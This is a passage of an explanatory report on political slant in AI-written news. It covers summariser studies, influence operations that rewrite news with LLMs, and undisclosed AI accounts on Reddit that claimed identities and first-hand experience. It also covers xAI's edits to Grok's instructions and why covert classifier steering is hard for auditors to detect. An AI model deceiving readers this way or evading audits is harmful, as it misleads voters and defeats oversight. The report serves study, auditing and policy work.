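*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* reports nearly the opposite of Yoo and Shin's result. The study tested the built-in summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, collecting 41,331 summaries. About 31 percent of slanted articles got a less slanted summary, while under 3 percent of neutral articles got a slanted one. The summaries also toned down anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it. Of the summary sentences, 2.5 percent contradicted the article and another 14.7 percent contained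 something the article did not support.

Most slanted articles therefore kept their slant when summarised. Averaged over the three browsers, 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with 23 percent of articles hostile to them. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of article may express their stance differently, so one loses more of it when shortened.

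Edge was the least even, softening 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The collection contained about 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. If every softened summary became neutral, someone who read the whole collection through Edge would see about 1.7 left-leaning summaries for every right-leaning one. A summariser can therefore make individual articles more neutral while moving the overall mix to one side.

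Neither study could have detected slant that depends on the user. Researchers at Princeton looked for it in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked election questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the memory setting stays the same.

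Switching on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation is that of the ratings given to the answers, so the figure is not comparable with the shifts in people's attitudes measured in persuasion experiments. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and its sources and tone hardly changed, so the researchers attribute the shift mainly to what the answers emphasised.

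Although the average difference was small, some individual differences were large. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and received the most pro-Democratic rating possible. These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change.

| Study | What the system received | What the researchers compared the output with | Who rated the slant |
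|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Shin | Ten invented statements and permission to take a side | The balance of the statements | GPT-4o |
| *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* | A published article and the browser's default request for a summary | The article | GPT-5.2 |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Election questions from a user's own account | The same user's answers with memory off | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 |

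These differences in design could produce much of the disagreement. A model that writes an article from ten conflicting statements has to decide what the story is, whereas a summariser works from a story a journalist has already written. Yoo and Shin also told their models that neutrality was optional, while the browser companies presumably want summaries that offend nobody. Yoo and Shin's newest models dated from early 2025, and the browser researchers collected their summaries in February and March 2026. Testing the same current models on both tasks would show how much each difference matters, but none of these studies did so.

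The browser and Princeton results are compatible. The browser researchers opened a fresh conversation for every article, so personal history could not influence the summaries. A product could reduce slant for a new user and still lean slightly towards a regular user's politics. An auditor who tests only new accounts would miss this, and testing real users' accounts requires volunteers willing to share the answers they receive.

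The choice of benchmark can also decide what counts as bias. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent automated users to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, the search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than any other political family, even though the questions named no party. An answer that warned against a far-right party would count the same as one that recommended it, so this result need not contradict the many studies that find a left-wing lean in chatbots.

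Damião and colleagues also had to decide how often each party ought to appear. Equal treatment, past results, current polls and press coverage give different answers, so they compared the mentions with each. The benchmark for the American election was also sensitive to the choice of topics. Of the topics Google returned, 83 percent mattered more to Republican voters, but this fell to 62 percent when the researchers left out the economy. They had less evidence on chatbots than on search engines, with only 205 chatbot answers across both elections.

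### News rewritten to order

Covert campaigns have used language models to slant real news since at least 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from partisan outlets almost word for word. Then its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

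The researchers know this because the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake. One note described the article above it as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump and portraying Democrats and Joe Biden negatively. The operators had evidently asked for the slant in a prompt.

After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. Previously the operators had needed articles that already had the right slant, but now they could add the slant to mainstream reports themselves. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else at the site, such as its staff or budget, changed at the same time.

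The rewritten news seems to have served mainly to make DCWeekly look like a working newsroom. The operators used that appearance to pass off more than a dozen invented stories as real reporting, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

DCWeekly has close links to a larger network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identifies twelve other sites that had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. More than 90 articles on one of them still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite French news from a conservative standpoint. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports over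 300 further sites set up in 2025.

The network's audience was small relative to its output. It registered 120 sites in three days in May 2024, but Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports that social media users had hardly shared the new AI-written articles by early June. Of 35 American-themed sites registered in January 2025, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media by September 2025.

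Most of the stories that spread were the targeted ones that people had written. For example, one post about Zelensky's supposed purchase of Highgrove House, described as a former home of King Charles, got more than 250,000 views in a day. That figure does not measure how many viewers believed the story.

Only Wack and colleagues tested how the campaign's articles affected readers. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine published before or after DCWeekly adopted AI. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators had therefore more than doubled their output without a detectable loss of persuasiveness per article. The experiment did not test whether the operators could get people to read the articles, which was the campaign's main difficulty.

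A campaign can avoid that difficulty by placing articles in existing outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that planted articles under the names of invented journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) puts the totals at seven false identities and nearly 100 articles.

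The same OpenAI report describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The centre deceived people about who ran it, so a bias classifier might have found little bias in its publications.

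Other campaigns produce comments instead of news. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that accounts probably based in China used ChatGPT to write social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's reports cover only people who used its own service. CopyCop's operators have probably moved to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safety training removed, which they run on their own servers, where no AI company can monitor or block their use.

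### Undisclosed agents on Reddit

The best archive of covert AI persuasion comes from a University of Zurich study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They did not tell the forum's users, and contacted its moderators only after the study had ended. Reddit banned the accounts and let the moderators release the comments.

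Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. In 67 percent, the AI referred to a social identity, such as the other person's religion or politics, or claimed one for itself. In 65 percent, it appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model cannot have. The system also tailored some comments to a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other language models had inferred from the user's past posts.

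For each reply, the system wrote sixteen drafts, and a language model compared them in a tournament to choose which one to post. This is the ranking method described earlier, presumably with drafts ranked by persuasiveness instead of slant. Of these cases, it is the closest to classifier guidance, although it used no gradients.

The forum's users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts reportedly earned 6 to 12 each. That suggests some effect, but the archive has no randomised comparison with other replies to the same posts. It also doesn't record which comments were personalised. Nor does it record which of several models wrote each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not link any tactic to a particular model, even with the full text.

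### An operator's instructions to Grok

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, is the clearest case of an operator changing a popular chatbot's politics. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. PolitiFact reported that it also instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

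The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok at different times and compared the answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July xAI's changes to Grok's instructions had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The instructions worked within days and cost almost nothing, but they were imprecise. Soon after the July changes, Grok also posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

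This case falls somewhere between an editorial line and covert persuasion. xAI published Grok's instructions, but it also presented Grok as politically neutral, and few users are likely to read the system prompt before asking a question.

A related fault in Grok 4 shows how easily an auditor could mistake an operator's intentions. When users asked the model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and followed that. An outsider might reasonably have concluded that Musk had ordered this. xAI said that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company then instructed the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not confirm it from Grok's answers.

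### Whether anyone has used classifier guidance

None of these records shows a campaign or newsroom steering text with a classifier's gradients. Where the operators' method is known, they mostly gave a language model written instructions. DCWeekly's operators also had a model score source articles, probably to help choose which to rewrite, but in the published examples it rated importance, not slant. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that even the American campaigns that openly experimented with AI text messages in 2026 relied on instructions and approved material.

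That is expected, because prompting takes less effort and usually works. CopyCop may become an exception, because its operators now appear to control their model's weights. Recorded Future also suspects that removing the safety training has made the model worse at following instructions, which would make classifier guidance more useful.

So far, though, the evidence points to fine-tuning. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future considers the sites' likely operator, has spoken of fine-tuning models on articles from the Russian state news agency TASS. He has denied that the sites he owns were part of a Russian influence operation.

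The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Outsiders learned about the prompts because operators pasted them into articles by accident or published them deliberately, and about the Reddit tournament because the researchers described it. Gradients are numbers inside a running program, so they leave no stray text in an article. Even prompts seldom leak. The French instruction appeared in about 90 of the 19,000 articles the network had published by then, less than half a percent, and a proofreader could have removed it from all of them.

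An auditor can learn little about the method from the text alone. Suppose a news app's summaries become more conservative after an update. A new prompt, a steering vector, a different model or a classifier's gradients could all have caused the change. An auditor who had the app summarise the same articles before and after the update could rule out a change in the news, but could not tell the other explanations apart.

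Gradient steering might leave one statistical trace, the gap described earlier between the steering classifier's score and the scores from other classifiers. To find it, an auditor would have to guess which classifier the operator had used. Even then, ranking many drafts with the same classifier would leave a similar gap. The operator's code or testimony from a member of staff would be much better evidence.

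Audits of text also don't measure how many people read it or how it affects them. The Princeton researchers cite surveys in which 8 to 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. An operator's usage logs could narrow that range for one product.

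## Safeguards: audits, labels, access limits and law

Liu and colleagues warned that P3SUM could be misused, and they planned to control access to its fine-tuned weights and allow only research use. This restriction was meant to address the first of the four claims, that an operator can push text toward a chosen slant with few resources.

### Restricting the weights

The plan covers only one component of the system. The paper also links to a public repository of code and data, and anyone can download RoBERTa-base, the model the generator was built from. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have posted the weights of POLITICS on Hugging Face in a file of about 500 megabytes. Volf and Simko's fine-tuned version is also there, and its page, *Text political leaning classifier based on POLITICS*, includes a few lines of code that load it with the POLITICS tokenizer. That tokenizer comes from RoBERTa, so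 the classifier should work with a generator like P3SUM's.

The restriction therefore withholds little more than the result of 20,000 training steps on a very small model. It might stop someone who wants partisan summaries the same day, but not a campaign that can register 120 websites in three days. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also license POLITICS for non-commercial use only. The license might deter an established newspaper, but a covert campaign would presumably ignore it.

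Even the withheld weights would be of little use to someone who wanted to misuse them. Human raters found only about half of P3SUM's summaries faithful to the facts, and a one-sentence prompt to a commercial chatbot produces better text. The restriction also hinders outside researchers, who would need permission or have to retrain the generator to run the deliberate-distortion experiment that the paper left out.

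Access limits are more useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. OpenAI disrupted the Iranian and Russian operations this way, but it cannot cut off a campaign that runs an open-weight model itself.

### Looking for slant in the file and in the output

Audits address the second claim, that readers do not notice the slant, by having someone else check for it. Inspecting the generator's file cannot reveal the steering, because classifier guidance leaves the file identical, byte for byte, whether λ is 0 or 4,000. Even if the file matches the developer's original, the summaries that readers receive may be slanted. The evidence is in the program that runs the model, which holds the target label and the value of λ, but outsiders rarely see that program.

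The output can be checked, but a single summary seldom proves that a system is slanted. A report can say that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims, or that it contained controversial claims but was well received. Either order is defensible, but a system that always used the first for one party and the second for the other would be slanted.

An auditor can look for such a pattern with pairs of articles that are identical except that the two parties have swapped places. For each pair, a rater decides which party came off better across the two summaries. With a neutral summariser, each party would come off better in about half of the pairs. If steering raised one party's share to 60 percent, the auditor would need about 200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If the rater picked the wrong party a quarter of the time, the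 apparent share would drop to 55 percent and the auditor would need nearly 800 pairs.

Those sample sizes are manageable, but an operator can make them much larger by steering only some topics. If the operator steered only articles about taxes, and these made up 5 percent of the sample, the overall share would be 50.5 percent, and detecting that would take about 78,000 pairs. An auditor who already suspected steering on taxes could test those articles alone and would again need about 200 pairs.

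### A measure of covert bias

Phan, Kim and colleagues ran the most developed test of this kind in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (May 2026). They paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They then asked each model to argue for and against both topics in a pair.

A language model, GPT-5.5, scored the answers on two measures. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers to the same request for differences in treatment, using a list of 38 manipulation techniques such as omitting context or presenting extreme examples as typical. For helpfulness consistency, it rated how directly and fully each answer met the request. A model needs a good score on both, since it could achieve balance by hedging everything, which would make its answers useless. Adopting whatever slant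 the user requests would make the answers helpful, but the model can then treat the two sides very differently.

In one published example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and instead offered criticism of specific doctrines and movements. When asked to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm and blamed them on the religion and its institutions.

Phan and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. They took Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and used about 500 prompts for each of the two measures. On the sentiment prompts, a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. The reward was the product of two scores:

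reward = balance score × helpfulness score

The balance score was highest when the answer fell midway between the samples. Because the program multiplied the scores, a perfectly balanced but useless answer scored zero overall, so the model could not get a high score by refusing everything.

The last column of the table shows results on a separate test that Anthropic published in 2025.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
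|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training, the small model beat every commercial model tested on these measures. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Some of the small model's gain in sentiment consistency may come from training to the test, since both judges used the same list of techniques. The model also improved on Anthropic's test, which is more independent.

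The sentiment scores warrant caution. GPT-5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, although the ranking of the models stayed the same with other judges. A language model wrote the sample answers, so the trained model would treat any lean in them as balanced. The topics are American or Western, and each test was a single question and answer, not a news summary. The paired topics are also not exact equivalents. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so an accurate writer would not criticise them in identical terms. Articles with the parties swapped avoid that problem, but a model may recognise that the events never happened.

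### The laboratories' own tests

Anthropic's even-handedness test uses pairs of requests from opposing sides of a dispute. A model does well if it helps with both or, when the request is unacceptable, declines both. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored about 90 percent on this test but about 40 percent on sentiment consistency. The gap is plausible because a model can help both sides by writing two complete essays, even if one is warm and the other grudging. A high even-handedness score is therefore weak evidence about framing, which matters most in a summary.

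OpenAI also published a test in 2025 that, according to Phan and colleagues, scores single answers for five kinds of bias and does not compare how helpful a model is to opposing sides. It can catch an openly partisan answer but would be less suited to detecting a slant that appears only across many answers.

Instructions alone did not solve the problem. When the researchers added Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt to Claude models, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell at about the same rate, so the average barely changed.

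### Why balanced training does not bind the operator

Consistency training changes a generator's phrase probabilities, but the operator applies classifier guidance afterwards. In the earlier tax example, one step with λ = 3 raised the probability of "death tax" from 26.9 to 91.5 percent. If balanced training had first brought the two phrases to 50 percent each, the same step would have raised "death tax" to 95.3 percent. The balanced model would end up slightly further right than the original because it started closer to the target.

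An operator could also simply ask a model for slanted text. Helpfulness consistency rewards a model for writing a full case for whichever side the user names, so the training may make it more likely to produce slanted text on request. This is reasonable in a general assistant, since people have good reasons to want a one-sided draft, but it means the training mainly protects readers against slant that nobody requested.

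The laboratories' tests have the same limit because they measure a model as its developer released it. Readers see the output of an app that may have added a prompt, a steering vector or a classifier, so an audit of steering has to test the app.

### Labelling text as AI-made

Labels are meant to make readers more careful, so they address the second and third claims. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

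In the experiment, the messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, but support among people shown the label ended 0.11 points higher than among those who saw no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 higher. The label therefore probably removed no more than about a fifth of the effect. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

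Among older participants, the AI label lowered support by about three points compared with the human label. The result otherwise held across party, education and experience with AI. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm views, which made an effect easier to find. They cite earlier studies in which people rated news as less trustworthy when it was labelled as AI-made, so readers may trust a text less and still be persuaded by its argument.

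The word "expert" may have strengthened the AI label, and a plain "AI-generated" label might work differently. Public attitudes may also have changed since 2024. The messages openly argued for a policy, so readers could see their purpose no matter who had written them. Nobody appears to have tested the label on a news summary with a hidden slant.

Even if a label made readers warier, it would not help them tell which summaries were slanted, or in which direction. An app would put the same label on every summary, whether it was written at λ = 0 or λ = 4,000 and whether it was steered left or right. In experiments, the bias warnings that did weaken persuasion told people which way the system leaned.

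### What European law covers

No EU rule in force in December 2026 prohibits slanted but truthful text as such. The closest is the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the ban covers a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must also materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system is banned only if it meets all of these conditions, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

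Covert steering could meet some of these conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines did not require a human intent to deceive, and they treated persuasion as lawful when it explains the system's objectives, which a secretly steered summariser does not do. The obstacle is the harm condition, because the recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* mentions "in particular" serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. That wording leaves room for other harms, but a slight shift in a reader's opinion of a tax is far less serious than the harms listed. European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections, which leaves regulators little to apply to such a case.

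The Act's disclosure duty is easier to apply. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a newspaper website that posts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The fine for leaving out the label can reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The EU delayed only the separate duty to embed machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market. That extension expired on 2 December 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Update on AI transparency in advertising*).

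A publisher does not need the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. According to the European Commission, the review must include at least fact-checking, and neither a spelling check nor a second AI system is enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

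These conditions are a sensible protection against invented facts, but a slanted summary can easily meet them because every statement in it may be true. An editor could set the summariser to favour one party, check each summary for accuracy and publish it without a label.

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, focuses on who sponsors a message rather than the technology used to produce it. Political advertisements must carry a notice that identifies them as such and names who paid for them. The definition covers messages published for a political actor and messages designed to influence a vote, but it excludes opinion and other editorial content unless a third party pays for it. The rules would probably cover a party that paid an app to slant its summaries, but not an app owner who slanted them out of conviction.

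The table applies the two disclosure duties to four kinds of steered summary.

| Who supplies the steered summary | AI label required? | Political sponsor named? |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper whose editor checks each one | No | No |
| A news app that publishes them unreviewed | Yes | No |
| A chatbot answering one user | No, but users must know they are talking to AI | No |
| A news app that publishes them unreviewed and takes a party's money for the slant | Yes | Probably |

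The third row follows from the Commission's view that a chatbot's news summary is not "published" if only the user who asked for it can see it. The maker of an app that wrote a separate summary for each reader might try the same argument. Neither duty requires anyone to disclose the direction of the slant in any of the four cases.

Stricter rules will apply from December 2027 to systems intended to influence elections. The AI Act classes them as high-risk, so developers must assess their risks before selling them in the EU. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a system counts only if its purpose is to influence voters, not if it is merely capable of doing so. It counts regardless of who runs it or whether it succeeds, but only if voters see its output directly. General recommender systems are therefore excluded,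 as are tools that write campaign material for staff.

A summariser that its owner had set to "right" for the week before an election might well qualify, but the owner's purpose would be hard to prove. Classifier guidance could help an investigator, since a stored target label and a date are much clearer evidence of purpose than a model's general tendency. But an outsider would first need a reason to demand the owner's files.

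The Digital Services Act contains the only EU rules that deal with scale. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to civic debate and elections. Those duties would not normally apply to a publisher's own news app, however many people read it.

### American procurement rules

The main US federal rule on ideological neutrality in AI covers government purchases. Executive Order 14319, signed by President Trump in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting both principles into contracts.

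The order does not cover what a private news app may publish. It affects the private market indirectly, since a company that sells one model to everyone may adjust it to keep its government customers.

The rule is a weak check on steering, even within government. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A contractor's system prompt and test results could therefore show no problem while a classifier adjusted the text after deployment. The exception for judgements that users can readily see is more promising, because it makes concealment part of the offence.

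### The free-expression objection

A law against political slant would regulate editors' choices about which facts to print and what to emphasise, and the US Supreme Court has long resisted such laws. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida statute that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The protection for text that no person wrote or reviewed is less settled, but a publisher who deliberately steers a summariser makes much the same choice as one who instructs a reporter.

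Punishing slant would also be hard in practice, because an official would have to decide where the centre is. Bias classifiers give conflicting results, and the political centre differs between the United States and Germany. A government that could fine news apps for slant would also be tempted to target its critics first.

A law can prohibit operators from hiding a political slant without restricting the slant itself. An operator who has set a target label knows what it is, so a rule requiring its disclosure would not need an official to decide what counts as politically neutral. Political advertising law already works this way, by requiring the sponsor's name and leaving the message to the sponsor.

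That reply is convincing for a stored target label, but less so for ordinary instructions. A prompt that asks for "emphasis on the cost to taxpayers" might be a partisan device or sound advice for a business paper. A duty to publish every such instruction would burden honest newsrooms far more than covert campaigns, which would ignore it. A narrower rule would apply only to operators who promise neutrality, because a false promise would mislead customers about what they are being sold, which consumer law already forbids. An operator that made no such promise could still slant its app's summaries without disclosing it.
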